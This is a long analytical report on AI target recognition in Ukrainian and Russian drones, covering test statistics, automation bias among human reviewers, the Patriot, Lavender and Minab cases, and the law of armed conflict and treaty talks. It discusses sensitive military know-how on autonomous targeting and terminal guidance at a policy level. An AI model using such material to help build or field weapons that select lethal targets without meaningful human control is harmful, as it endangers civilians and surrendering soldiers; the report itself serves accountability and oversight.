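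A standard accuracy test would not reveal that a network fails to distinguish wounded or surrendering soldiers from other infantry, because the test labels them all as infantry. If 20 of 1,000 soldiers in the test pictures are wounded or surrendering, a network that marks all 1,000 as infantry gets a perfect score.

Civilians make target recognition harder. A farmer with a long tool can look like a soldier with a rifle, and soldiers drive civilian cars. Russia has claimed that its AI landmines can tell soldiers from civilians. Toby Walsh, an Australian professor of artificial intelligence, publicly disputed this, and Russia banned him from the country, according to Даниленко in *There's one thing Orwell got wrong*.

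### The September 2026 trials

Ukraine has begun to test its guidance software more systematically. In September 2026 the Ministry of Defence and Brave1, the government's defence innovation cluster, announced what they called the first large-scale trial under a single scenario. Under the rules in the ministry's *Ministry of Defence and Brave1 conduct large-scale testing of drones*, each drone had to fly 2 km, acquire a moving, lightly armoured vehicle from at least 500 metres away, and hit it with the pilot's hands off the controls.

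Each of the seven companies had up to three attempts, at most 21 in all, and needed two hits to pass. Six passed, and the ministry recommended their systems for procurement.

A pass says little about any one system. If a drone hits with probability p on each independent attempt, then:

chance of passing = 3p² − 2p³

A system that hits half the time therefore has a 50% chance of passing. That chance rises to 78% for a system that hits 70% of the time and to 97% for one that hits 90% of the time. Even after three hits out of three, the true hit rate could be as low as 37%, at 95% confidence.

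The results are more informative taken together. If each of the seven systems hit only half the time, six or more would pass in 6% of such trials. So at least some of them probably hit more than half the time on this course.

The published criteria count only hits on the assigned vehicle. A drone that struck a different vehicle would presumably have received the same mark as one that hit nothing. Neither the ministry nor LB.ua's *Brave1 explains how it tests drone auto-targeting on moving ground targets* (2026) mentions decoys, civilian vehicles or friendly troops on the course. If the assigned vehicle was the only one there, the software could not have selected the wrong one.

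This was a reasonable way to quickly choose which guidance modules to buy, especially since the ministry says a person still decides on each strike, but it didn't test whether the software can tell a legitimate target from anything else.

The announcements don't mention jamming either, although Brave1 can run tests under it. In separate trials described in the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Brave1 tests a new type of FPV drones in field trials*, drones from eight manufacturers flew up to 25 km and attacked targets under several types of electronic warfare.

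Strikes on wrong targets become a bigger problem as AI guidance is used more. The ministry says successful strikes with AI guidance have increased tenfold since the start of 2026, but it gives no starting figure. If 1% of attacks hit the wrong object, 1,000 attacks would produce about ten mistakes and 10,000 would produce about a hundred.

An expert interviewed for GZERO Media's *In Ukraine’s AI-enabled war against Russia, humans still call the shots* said Ukraine did not allow full autonomy because there were still far too many mistakes and false positives. Without published error rates, outsiders can't tell how far the software is from being good enough for full autonomy.

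### How much a clean record proves

A more demanding test might show the software 100 scenes, each with a military vehicle and a civilian one, and count how often it selects the civilian one. Even if it never did, the true error rate might not be zero. With an error rate of p, the chance of 100 independent runs without a mistake is:

(1 − p)¹⁰⁰

For an error rate of 3%, this chance is 4.8%, so the software would pass about one such test in 21. By convention, statisticians report the error rate at which the chance falls to 5% and call it the upper limit at 95% confidence. For more than about 20 runs, this limit is close to 3 divided by the number of runs.

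| Runs without a mistake | Upper limit on the error rate | Mistakes in 10,000 attacks at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 63% | 6,300 |
| 21 | 13% | 1,300 |
| 100 | 3% | 300 |
| 300 | 1% | 100 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10 |

The true rate may be far below the limit, but the test can't show that it is.

These figures hold only if the runs are independent. A hundred frames of one parked bus count as roughly one trial. If testers make ten runs at each of ten sites, and the site alone determines whether the software succeeds, they have done only ten trials, and the upper limit is 26% instead of 3%.

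The result also applies only to conditions like those in the test. Software that made no mistakes in a thousand runs in July could still select the wrong vehicle in 30% of cases in January. Testers can check known differences separately, such as snow, night, decoys and each new camera, but each condition needs enough runs. If they test four conditions with 25 runs each and see no errors, the upper limit on the error rate is about 11% for each condition.

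Repeating a test until it succeeds can also produce a misleading record. Software with a 3% error rate has a 4.8% chance of completing 100 runs without a mistake. If its developers conduct this 100-run test ten times, making only trivial changes in between, the chance of at least one perfect result rises to 39%. The testers should publish the failed tests too.

### Updating faster than anyone can test

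Developers in this war release new versions quickly. More than 100 companies use combat data in the Brave1 Dataroom to train, validate and fine-tune their models, according to *Development of interceptor drones*. In UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine's Brave1 program attracts 45 foreign firms to trial drones*, Brave1's head, Andrii Hrytseniuk, pitched the program to foreign manufacturers by saying they need not wait months for permits and get feedback almost instantly. Russia works in a similar way. Bondar found that its most successful military AI comes from companies that also serve civilian customers and retrain their models continuously.

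If Russia puts a new type of cage on its tanks, a network trained before the change may miss them until somebody retrains it. A six-month test programme would approve software for tanks that no longer looked the same.

But retraining changes weights throughout the network, so an update that fixes one fault can create another. In an invented test of 1,000 scenes, the old version gets 900 right and the new one 920. The new version may have corrected 70 of the old errors and made 50 new ones. If most of the new errors involve civilian vehicles in rain, the update is worse where it matters most, even though its average score has risen.

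The old version's clean record therefore doesn't carry over, and repeating every test flight soon becomes impossible. To show that the error rate is below 0.1%, testers need about 3,000 clean runs. At 15 minutes each, these would take 750 hours, or just over a month of flying day and night, so a company that updates its network every month could not finish testing one version before the next was ready.

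A practical compromise is to keep a large library of recorded scenes and run every new version on it before release. A computer can process thousands of clips in hours, and developers can see which scenes the new version gets wrong that the old one got right. The library should contain decoys, empty fields, friendly vehicles and civilians, and the developers must not train the software on it. It also needs new scenes regularly, because a company that checks every version against the same clips will gradually fit its software to them.

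Recorded video can't show what happens after a drone locks on to the wrong object, because the drone turns towards that object and its camera view no longer matches the recording. Some real flights are therefore still necessary. Ideally, a few units would get the new software version first, with the old one kept ready in case the new one does worse.

The amount of retesting needed depends on what the software decides. If a pilot has already selected a tank and can see the result, it may be acceptable to limit retesting to a check against the library and a few dozen flights in order to keep up with the enemy. A drone that chooses among the objects it finds after losing contact needs far more testing, because a newly introduced fault could make it select the wrong target the next day, and the crew might never learn what it hit.

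## Does a person who approves each target really control the decision?

Ukraine relies mainly on a person who approves the target to catch errors that tests miss. Kateryna Bondar of CSIS told GZERO Media that software had once classified a Ukrainian soldier as Russian, but people noticed the mistake and nobody died. She said the armed forces kept a person in the process more for safety than for ethical reasons.

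A person who approves each target controls the decision only if they have time to look at the target, information that doesn't come from the software, some knowledge of how the software goes wrong, and the power to refuse.

Suppose, as an invented example, that a person must approve every target and that 10 of every 200 alerts mark the wrong object. A reviewer who judges each alert independently and catches nine out of ten mistakes would approve one wrong target. A reviewer who tends to agree with the software and catches only one mistake in five would approve eight.

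### What a Ukrainian reviewer has to work with

In 2024 Avengers was detecting 12,000 items of equipment a week, or one every 50 seconds. One reviewer working around the clock could keep up by spending 20 seconds on most alerts and five minutes on every tenth, which may be long enough to message the crew that filmed the object. In practice many people share the work. At an average of 50 seconds per alert, about four people working 40 hours a week could review them all. False alerts would add to the work, but an army could find the staff.

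Reviewers are rushed when many alerts arrive at once. If a Russian attack sets off 30 alerts in five minutes at one command post, a lone reviewer has an average of ten seconds for each.

As Andreasen described for the Modern War Institute, reviewers can label an object "unknown", and the strike crew can judge the attached picture again. But the reviewer and the software usually work from the same video. If branches hide the red cross on a van, neither can detect it.

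Drone pilots may have even less information. A report by Radio Svoboda includes an enthusiastic comment that you might not even see a target when the AI has already drawn a box around it from a kilometre away. A pilot who approves the target at that point is relying entirely on the software. In the June 2026 interceptor test, the pilot avoided this by flying closer until the shape was clear.

It isn't publicly known what Ukraine tells its reviewers about Avengers' false alarms. A confidence score on the screen may not help them. According to Air Force Times, an experimental US Air Force targeting system in 2021 was right about 25% of the time in real conditions, while rating its confidence at 90%.

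Ukrainian reviewers can reject an alert, and commanders can decline to attack. Every Ukrainian drone company that spoke to Air Force Times said it left the final strike decision to an operator. But with terminal guidance, the operator may make that decision while the drone is still 500 metres or more from the target. If jamming then cuts the link, the operator can't call off the strike.

### Why people accept a wrong suggestion

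Automation bias is the habit of relying on a machine's suggestion more than its reliability justifies, even when other evidence contradicts it. A reviewer may accept a false alert, or overlook a tank in plain view because the software raised no alert. The opposite habit, algorithm aversion, is rejecting a machine's advice despite good evidence that it is reliable.

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023, journal version 2024), Horowitz and Kahn studied these habits in 9,000 adults from nine countries. Each participant looked at ten pictures of partly hidden aircraft and had 7 or 10 seconds to classify each one as friendly or hostile. In most rounds, participants then received advice that they were told came from an AI algorithm or a human analyst. They were also told whether this adviser had gone through extensive testing and training or was still going through it. The experimenters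 decided at random whether the advice was right, and participants could change their answer after receiving it.

People switched their answers in 23% of the rounds with advice. After AI advice, the estimated rate was 20% for people with the least background in AI, 25% for those with a moderate amount and 16% for those with the most. People with a moderate background therefore seem to rely on AI the most. People switched more often in the harder rounds.

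But switching isn't always a mistake, because some of the advice was right. The participants also had good reason to take advice, because they did little better than guessing on their own. In five practice rounds with no time limit, they averaged 2.65 correct answers, while tossing a coin would average 2.5.

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) examines responses to good and bad advice separately. It reports the same experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compares them with 702 civilians of similar age and education from the earlier survey. In the easier rounds, where participants could see enough to check the advice themselves, the cadets followed wrong AI advice an estimated 8% of the time and the civilians 18%.

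This is encouraging, but it doesn't show that training caused the difference, because the cadets differed from the civilians in other ways. They were also answering a 12-minute survey, not working under fire. And they switched nearly twice as often when the instructions described the adviser as extensively tested, although in this experiment the description was unrelated to whether the advice was right. A manufacturer's inflated claim could affect a reviewer in the same way.

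Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of cases. This figure probably overstates algorithm aversion, because it seems to include many people whose first answer was already right and who had nothing to change. The total number of cases is close to the number expected if the researchers had counted every easy round with AI advice.

Better software can make reviewers less careful. Kahn and colleagues cite a review of earlier research in which people made more of these errors when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. A reviewer who has just seen 500 correct alerts has little reason to study the next one. AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* describes a similar danger in healthcare, where experiments found that people using AI performed slightly better in some situations and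 much worse in others.

### The Patriot crews in 2003

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, the US Army's Patriot air-defence system shot down two allied aircraft, killing three people. The system identified targets by programmed criteria, but its crews had much the same job as people who review AI alerts today.

One of the aircraft was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), a Patriot display showed it as a missile that homes in on radars, heading straight for the Patriot crew. The crew's equipment queried the Tornado's transponder and got no reply. The crew then fired, killing both airmen.

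The crew had about a minute to decide. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they lacked a full picture of the aircraft around them. They had not loaded one of the sets of identification codes, and the Tornado's transponder had a fault that the two airmen didn't know about. The crew's training had taught them to react quickly and trust the system, but had given them little practice in recognising false alarms. They could have held their fire, and the inquiry found that the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed. But waiting could have killed them if the target had been a missile.

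False alarms were a serious danger because real attacks were so rare. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, counted 41,000 coalition flights and nine enemy ballistic missiles that Patriot engaged. If the system had mistaken one flight in 10,000 for a missile, it would have raised about four false alarms alongside the nine real ones. Two of 11 Patriot launches actually hit allied aircraft, according to Breaking Defense.

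Explanations differ on how much the crews' training was to blame. The Army admitted in a briefing, described in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), that 12 years of training focused on ballistic missiles had weakened officers' ability to keep track of aircraft. John Hawley, an Army psychologist with 35 years' experience of Patriot, concluded that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automatic.

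*Machine Failing* (Ding, 2024) puts more weight on how the Army acquired the software, which left its developers out of touch with the soldiers who used it. The British inquiry supports part of this, as it found that the criteria for recognising a missile were too broad because they covered types from around the world instead of the ones Iraq was known to have. The crew had one minute, which gave them little chance to correct for this.

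### Lavender in Gaza

A reviewer can often recognize a howitzer in an image, but needs other intelligence to tell whether a man in ordinary clothes belongs to an armed group.

In April 2024 the Israeli magazine +972 published allegations by six unnamed intelligence officers that an Israeli system called Lavender had used surveillance data to mark as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. Reviewers reportedly spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly checking that the target was a man, even though the army knew that the system was wrong in about 10% of cases. At that rate, Lavender would have wrongly marked some 3,700 people, and this check would not have caught the errors that involved men.

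The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants. It said that Lavender was a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people to attack, and that analysts had to examine each target independently. Kahn and colleagues, citing a later Washington Post article, say the reports that people had only seconds to decide were "likely incorrect". In their view, Israel's use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence commanders were willing to accept. They mention this only in a footnote and don't examine the evidence themselves. There seems to be no public record of the reviews that would settle the dispute.

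If commanders did choose that level, their choice may have mattered more than the time reviewers spent on each name. Accepting weaker evidence can add thousands of people to a list at once. A reviewer who sees one name at a time, with a summary from the same database, may be unable to tell which names rest on weak evidence.

### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, a Tomahawk cruise missile hit a primary school in Minab. UN and Iranian officials cited by Air Force Times said at least 168 people died, more than 100 of them under 12. Other counts are lower. The school stood beside a Revolutionary Guard naval base and had once been inside its perimeter.

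The best-supported explanation is outdated intelligence. The Washington Post (2026) reported that an error on the target list probably caused the strike. In 2019 an analyst had recorded changes at the site, according to a Los Angeles Times investigation summarised in The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. But the analyst's software was not connected to the official target database, so the note never reached commanders. The warning therefore seems to have got lost, although some press reports say the military ignored warnings.

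The role of AI is less clear. US forces were using Palantir's Maven Smart System, which combines satellite images, radar and other intelligence and can suggest targets and weapons. It reportedly included Anthropic's language model Claude. The United States hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or about one every 86 seconds on average.

In *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026), former military officials and people familiar with parts of the campaign blame the people who built the target list over many years. These sources say reviewers would have looked at the site again 24 to 48 hours before the strike, but without comparing new and old satellite images, they had little reason to doubt the list.

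*Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) cites a September Bloomberg report that an unreleased Pentagon review had found several causes of the strike, including over-reliance on AI, outdated images and staff cuts. The headline overstates the finding, since AI was only one of the causes. Both accounts could be partly right, since people may have put the school on the target list and confidence in a fast system may have discouraged a last check.

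Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, Outlook India reported in September. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in this strike, according to The Next Web. A person probably did approve the strike, but approval could do little good if the images were seven years old, as the New York Times reported. Someone checking a list of coordinates can't see the target just before impact, as Ukrainian FPV pilots usually can.

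As far as public reporting shows, the Pentagon has not published its findings on the Iran school strike. Investigators submitted them to US Central Command in April, according to a CNN report carried by KEYT. Members of Congress demanded their release on 13 July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). Newsweek reported on 26 November that they had still not been released.

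### What people get wrong by themselves

Minab can also serve as an argument for more automation. Albergotti thinks AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake, because software can compare satellite images and search public information far faster than people. Reuters found the school in Iranian business listings. Some targeting experts told the Los Angeles Times that an automatic check against public maps could flag such cases for a person to review.

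A check like this might add little work. If it flagged 5% of 1,000 targets and an analyst spent half an hour on each flagged target, that would take 25 hours. But it would miss a school that wasn't in the public sources, and reviewers might start to treat the lack of a flag as proof that a site was safe to attack.

People also make fatal mistakes when the machine is right. CSET's *AI Safety and Automation Bias* describes how the American warship Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 while fighting Iranian vessels, killing nearly 300 people. The ship's Aegis air-defence system correctly showed a civilian aircraft climbing, but the crew reported a military aircraft descending, and fired. The US Navy had trained its crews to trust their own judgement over the system, the opposite of the Army's approach with Patriot.

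The same caution applies to ordinary image analysis. Pentagon data published in 2024 showed that Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, according to Air Force Times. Its accuracy fell below 30% in conditions such as bad weather, though the software has probably improved since then. Even human analysts were correct only 84% of the time.

### How to keep the review meaningful

A reviewer adds most when their mistakes differ from the software's. One way to encourage this is to ask for the reviewer's judgement before showing the software's. For example, Vezha could show where an object is but hide the suggested label until the reviewer has chosen one. Participants in the aircraft experiments answered before they saw the advice, but the civilians still followed wrong advice 18% of the time. No comparison group saw the advice first, so the experiments don't show how much this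 order helped.

Supervisors can also mix known false alerts into the queue, as long as these can't reach the live map. This would help distinguish good software from inattentive review, since both produce long runs of approvals. It would also give reviewers a reason to stay alert. If a reviewer approves 10 of 100 false alerts, the true rate at which they approve such alerts is probably between 5% and 18%.

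People stop reading confirmation requests when they get too many of them. Military Times' *The military's fabled human in the loop for AI is dangerously misleading* (2026) describes a radiotherapy machine that often stopped with poorly explained error messages. Operators got used to pressing "P" to proceed, sometimes hundreds of times a day. When a real malfunction occurred, one operator kept restarting the machine and gave a patient repeated overdoses. An army could allow quick approval for a map entry but require a slower check, perhaps by two people working separately, before an attack on a person or on a type of vehicle that civilians also use.

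For fixed targets, the software could block approval until somebody adds a recent image. The delay should rarely matter, because the target can't move in the meantime.

Designers also have to choose what happens if nobody responds. In automatic mode, Patriot fires unless an operator stops it, while in semi-automatic mode it waits for a person to approve. Waiting is usually safer for civilians and friendly forces, but it can be fatal for a crew facing many missiles at once. The Defense Science Board accepted that heavy missile attacks would require a largely automatic system but still recommended giving operators more control. CSET adds that in some of the 2003 incidents the system was in semi-automatic mode and a person confirmed the false target.

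Operators also need to know what errors to expect. CSET recommends qualification standards for users, and the advocacy group ARI argues in *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) that the US military should certify the design of such systems before awarding contracts. In Ukraine, where developers update software quickly, giving operators a short list of each new version's known errors might be more practical than repeating a whole training course.

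A reviewer's power to refuse a target depends on what happens to reviewers who use it. If a commander criticises a reviewer for every tank that gets away, but nobody checks what the approved strikes hit, approving is safer for the reviewer's career. Supervisors could check a random sample of approvals and refusals against later footage and tell reviewers which were wrong.

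## What does the law require, and who answers for a wrong strike?

No treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons, but the general law of armed conflict applies to them as it does to artillery. Its main rules are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions. Russia and Ukraine are parties to the protocol. The United States is not, though it accepts many of its rules as customary law.

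These rules bind the people who plan and carry out an attack. A drone can't obey or break the law, so if software will pick the target, people have to make sure before launch that it will pick a lawful one.

Suppose a commander wants to cut off an enemy brigade's fuel. Jamming will break the radio link, so the crew sends a drone to a 10 km stretch of road and sets it to attack the first fuel tanker it recognises.

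### Distinction, proportionality and precautions

The principle of distinction allows attacks on combatants and military objectives but not on civilians or civilian objects. An object is a military objective if its nature, location, purpose or use contributes effectively to military action, and if destroying it would bring a definite military advantage at the time.

The difference between nature and use is crucial for software that recognises objects by type. An air-defence radar is military by nature, so recognising one correctly settles most of the legal question. A fuel tanker is a military objective only if the army is using it or plans to, and a camera can't show who will receive the fuel. The commander would need other grounds to believe that every tanker on that stretch of road belonged to the army, such as evidence that the enemy had closed it to civilians.

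Attacks on people are even harder to justify. If attackers doubt whether a person is a civilian, they must treat that person as one. Even in an area with no civilians, a drone that attacks everyone it detects, like those Oleksandr Kokhanovskyy described near Chasiv Yar, could unlawfully kill a surrendering soldier.

Even when the target is lawful, proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage the attacker anticipates. The law has no formula for this comparison, which depends on what the commander could reasonably expect beforehand, not on how the attack turned out.

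That expectation can vary greatly along a single road. Suppose a bus with 30 passengers passes every 20 minutes, and the explosion is dangerous within 30 metres. A bus travelling at 60 km/h spends 3.6 seconds within that distance of a parked tanker, so a strike at a random moment has a 0.3% chance of endangering it. If the tanker is at a checkpoint where every bus waits for two minutes, the chance is 10%. A drone that looks only for tankers would attack in both places. The commander could exclude the checkpoint from the search area, but would have to know about it first.

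The third principle, precautions in attack, requires planners to do everything feasible to verify the target and to choose weapons and methods that minimise civilian harm. "Feasible" means practically possible in the circumstances. If the unit had a fibre-optic drone that could reach the road, sending an autonomous drone that nobody could call back might break this rule. If no piloted drone could get through, the commander would have more reason to use the autonomous one, but would still need adequate grounds to think its target would be lawful.

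Attackers must also cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target isn't military or that the civilian harm would be excessive. The crew can't do this once it loses its link to the weapon, so any remaining safeguard has to be in the software or in the limits people set before launch.

### What can change after launch

Before launching the drone, the commander would need to know how often the software mistakes other vehicles for tankers on that kind of road and in that weather. The commander would also need to know who uses the road at that hour, how far the drone might drift, and what it does if its time runs out before it finds a target. It might crash harmlessly in a field, or it might attack the next best object.

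Some facts may change during a drone's flight. Civilians may start to evacuate along the road, a friendly patrol may capture a tanker, or a local ceasefire may begin. A drone flying at 100 km/h takes an hour to travel 100 km, so even information that was accurate at launch may be out of date when the drone arrives.

A short search reduces the risk. Suppose 12 civilian lorries an hour use the road and the software mistakes 1% of them for tankers. If no real tanker appears, about two lorries would pass during a ten-minute search, with a 2% chance of at least one mistake. During a two-hour search, 24 would pass and the chance would be 21%. Searching a smaller area reduces the risk in much the same way, and makes it easier for someone to check the whole area just before launch.

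### Reviewing a weapon that changes with an update

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a state that develops or acquires a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. So reviewers might approve the tanker drone for use against air-defence radars but not on roads that civilians use.

The reviewers need evidence of how the weapon performs in its expected use. For target selection, that would include error rates with civilian vehicles, decoys, snow and partly hidden objects. A count of hits on a single assigned vehicle, such as the one Ukraine published after its September 2026 trials, would not be enough.

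Each state conducts its own reviews and doesn't have to publish them, so outsiders usually can't tell how thorough they were. Article 36 doesn't specify which software updates require a new review. A change that helps a drone hold its course in wind probably doesn't require one, but a change that lets it choose a target after losing contact makes it a different weapon for legal purposes, even if the airframe, camera and computer are the same. Gerald Mako points out in Small Wars Journal that military institutions wrote their rules for hardware that changes little in service, while an update can greatly expand what a drone does a week after delivery.

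### Who could be responsible

Mako asks whether the engineers, the manufacturer, the commander or the state should be held responsible when a weapon selects its own target. More than one of them can be responsible, because they face different kinds of liability.

Responsibility is clearest for the state. Under Additional Protocol I, a state is responsible for everything that members of its armed forces do, and it may have to pay compensation if they break the rules. It can't avoid responsibility by blaming the software, because its soldiers launched the drone. But a reasonable mistake about a target may not break the rules.

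Russia's invasion was itself unlawful, which makes some claims simpler. The Register of Damage for Ukraine, which the Council of Europe set up in 2023, records claims for harm from Russia's wrongful acts, including deaths. The family of someone killed by a Russian drone probably wouldn't have to prove how the drone's software chose the target.

A commander can be criminally responsible for ordering an unlawful attack. Under the doctrine of command responsibility, commanders can also be responsible for failing to prevent or punish crimes by their subordinates. This doctrine fits autonomous weapons badly because software isn't a subordinate and can't commit a crime. If no person committed a crime, the doctrine doesn't apply, and prosecutors would have to show that the commander's own decision to use the weapon was criminal.

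An operator's responsibility depends on what they knew and could do. An operator who enters a civilian market as the search area shares responsibility for the attack, even under orders. But if a headquarters prepared the drone's settings, the person who launched it may have had no way of knowing the settings were wrong.

Developers are usually the furthest from the decision to strike. An engineer who knowingly built software to hunt civilians could be guilty of assisting a crime, but one who overlooked a batch of mislabelled pictures would be very unlikely to face a war crimes charge. If a company hid poor test results from the army, national laws on fraud or defective products might apply, and the commander would have a better defence.

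The International Criminal Court can try Russians for war crimes in Ukraine, although Russia isn't a member. But when Ukraine joined the court in January 2025, it declared that for seven years it would not accept the court's jurisdiction over war crimes by its own nationals. Ukrainian courts would therefore normally have to handle a wrongful strike by a Ukrainian crew.

### Deliberate attacks and bad judgement

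Imagine three commanders who use identical drones, each of which kills four civilians. The first sent the drone to a market to kill people there. The second sent it to a busy road despite test results showing that 30% of the vehicles it targeted were civilian. The third had a careful test report showing an error rate of 1%, but fresh snow had raised the true rate to 30%.

The attack on the market is plainly a war crime, and the software does not change that, because the attackers intended to kill civilians and used the drone to do it.

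The commander who ignored the 30% error rate may not have wanted any civilian to die. The International Criminal Court generally requires intent and knowledge, which includes awareness that a result will occur in the ordinary course of events. A prosecutor might argue that repeated use of such a drone meets this test, but a single launch would be harder to prosecute. Additional Protocol I may cover more cases, because it makes certain "wilful" attacks on civilians a serious crime, and the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia interpreted "wilful" to include recklessness but not negligence.

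The commander who relied on the careful report probably committed no crime, unless the snow should have been an obvious warning. Something may still have gone wrong earlier, perhaps in the weapons review or in the instructions that came with the drone. If nobody investigates, the next unit may repeat the mistake.

These distinctions also apply to the strike on the petrol station in Zaporizhzhia. If people chose this civilian site as the target, as Ukrainian officials believe, the main legal question is why they chose it. Russia might argue that Ukraine's army was using the fuel, and a court would then ask what evidence the planners had and how much civilian harm they expected. It would matter much less whether the software aimed at a propane tank or the drone merely flew to coordinates. The software's role would matter more if people had chosen only a district and let the software select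 the target within it.

### Investigating without a log

An investigator has to establish what the drone did and what people knew when they sent it. If the drone's computer survives, the wreckage may show some of what the drone did, but it won't contain the test results the commander had read or the warnings sent to headquarters.

Flying drones over the site later is of limited help. Kokhanovskyy said that after the attack near Chasiv Yar, operators flew other drones into the area and found that "a couple of soldiers, and one truck" had been hit, according to UNITED24 Media's *Should Ukraine Have to Justify Its Use of Battlefield AI?* That would explain how he knew the result without live video, but it wouldn't show whether the soldiers were fighting, wounded or surrendering when the drones attacked.

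A crew should have records on the ground even if the drone loses its link and never comes back. Before launch, the crew can save the software version, the search area, the time limit, the permitted types of target and the name of the person who approved the mission. These records would show whether a commander had set sensible limits that the drone then failed to follow. But the army that launched the drone holds them, and it has little reason to give them to the other side during a war.

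Diplomats disagreed about how much of this to put in writing. Before the March 2026 session, Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament programme that follows the UN talks, reported that some participants wanted to restore language on predictability, traceability and reliability. They said governments had previously agreed on this language but the draft omitted it.

### What governments allow now

NPR reported in October 2026 that dozens of Ukrainian units were using The Fourth Law's terminal guidance, which applies AI in the final stage of an attack. Mako's statement that Ukraine "prohibits the use of AI during the final stage of target interception" therefore can't be right if taken literally.

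UNITED24 Media instead reports that the defence ministry's rules prohibit fully autonomous operation and require people to verify targets in the final stages of interception. Mako's version may be a garbled account of these rules. Terminal guidance meets the verification requirement if the pilot's choice of target counts as verifying it. A second check just before impact would be hard to carry out, because the link has often failed by then.

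The same article says Ukraine has no official policy or framework on deploying AI-driven autonomous weapons. Perhaps the ministry has operating rules but no published policy. Any rules it has don't seem to have prevented experiments, since Mykhailo Fedorov acknowledged trials in Crimea.

In his September 2026 speech to the UN General Assembly, President Volodymyr Zelensky warned that AI could lead decisions on the battlefield as soon as 2027, according to NPR. A year earlier, he had told the assembly that the world needed rules for AI in weapons.

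Russia holds that existing law already governs autonomous weapons. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that Russia referred the November conference to its earlier working paper, in which it argued that the talks must balance humanitarian concerns against states' defence interests.

The US Department of Defense has a more detailed public policy, Directive 3000.09, which it issued in 2012 and revised in 2023. In August 2026, Mako still described the 2023 version as the governing text. The directive doesn't ban autonomous weapons, but it requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Many autonomous weapons must also pass a review by senior officials before development and again before use.

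A weapon must also finish its attack within the time and area that its commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or ask an operator for further input. A tanker drone that left its stretch of road and had no link to an operator would have to stop. Mako thinks the directive is too unclear about what level of judgement is "appropriate", especially under jamming, and wants the department to state when people may be absent from the decision.

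### The argument over new rules

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wants a treaty on autonomous weapons. Since 2021 it has recommended banning those whose effects people can't sufficiently predict and those that target people. For the rest, it recommends limiting the types of target, the area, the duration and the situations of use, and ensuring that a person can step in. Under such rules, the tanker drone would probably be unlawful on a road with civilian traffic, while a gun that shoots down incoming missiles at sea could stay in service.

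The main argument for a treaty is that existing rules require a result without setting out how to achieve it. They require a commander to verify targets as far as feasible but don't specify whether a drone may search for ten minutes or ten hours. Two conscientious lawyers could give different answers. Georgia Hinds, a legal adviser at the Red Cross, told UNITED24 Media that there is clearly a need for clarity.

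States that consider existing law sufficient reply that the same general rules have covered homing torpedoes and missiles for decades. The United States would mostly leave each state to impose its own controls in line with that law, according to Bot Mutiny's *Russia and US Seek to Block Binding Rules on Autonomous Weapons* (2026), which summarises a Guardian report. Mako adds that adversaries might ignore or get around a total ban, so he prefers international standards for testing and accountability. But governments have been reluctant to make voluntary commitments too. Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (2026) reported that only about a third of the countries at a military AI summit in February 2026 agreed to its declaration, and that the United States and China stayed out.

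Another objection is that Ukrainian soldiers may die if Ukraine keeps a promise to give up drones that select targets under jamming while Russia, which made no such promise, uses them. Andrew Hoskins, a professor at the University of Edinburgh, told UNITED24 Media that a country facing an existential threat "will use whatever means possible". In NPR's report, Yaroslav Azhnyuk of The Fourth Law rejects the idea that AI is a special case, comparing it to fire and steel, which people can also use for good or bad.

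Ukraine has already acted on this reasoning with another weapon. In 2025 Zelensky signed a decree to leave the treaty that bans anti-personnel mines, which Russia had never joined. If a country is at war when its withdrawal would take effect, the treaty keeps it bound until the war ends, because countries are most tempted to leave when they most want the weapon.

The argument from survival is strong against a ban on particular equipment but much weaker against the rules that protect civilians, because Additional Protocol I binds a country to those rules even when its enemy breaks them. Many of the proposed limits would also do little to weaken Ukraine's defence. A drone that hunts radars or armoured vehicles in an area without civilians could probably comply, and limits on area and time also benefit friendly troops. Ukraine would find the ban on targeting people hardest to accept, because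 Russia attacks with small groups of infantry.

A treaty would make the most difference to attacks like the one Kokhanovskyy described, where the targets may be enemy soldiers but nobody checks each one. It would matter less for a deliberate attack on a civilian petrol station, which is already illegal whatever guides the drone.

### The November 2026 conference

The UN talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which restricts weapons such as mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement.

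On 4 September 2026 the convention's expert group adopted its report by consensus after three years of work. According to a United Nations transcript, its chair had led it to agreement on "a set of elements of an instrument without prejudging its nature". AFP's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) described the text as defining these weapons and as a first step towards talks on a possible treaty.

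Support for going further looked broad, but the counts measured different things:

- On 22 October, 50 states, including France, Germany and Italy, called for a strict mandate to negotiate.
- On 29 October, 163 countries voted for a resolution on these weapons in the UN General Assembly, according to Løvold (2026), in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*.
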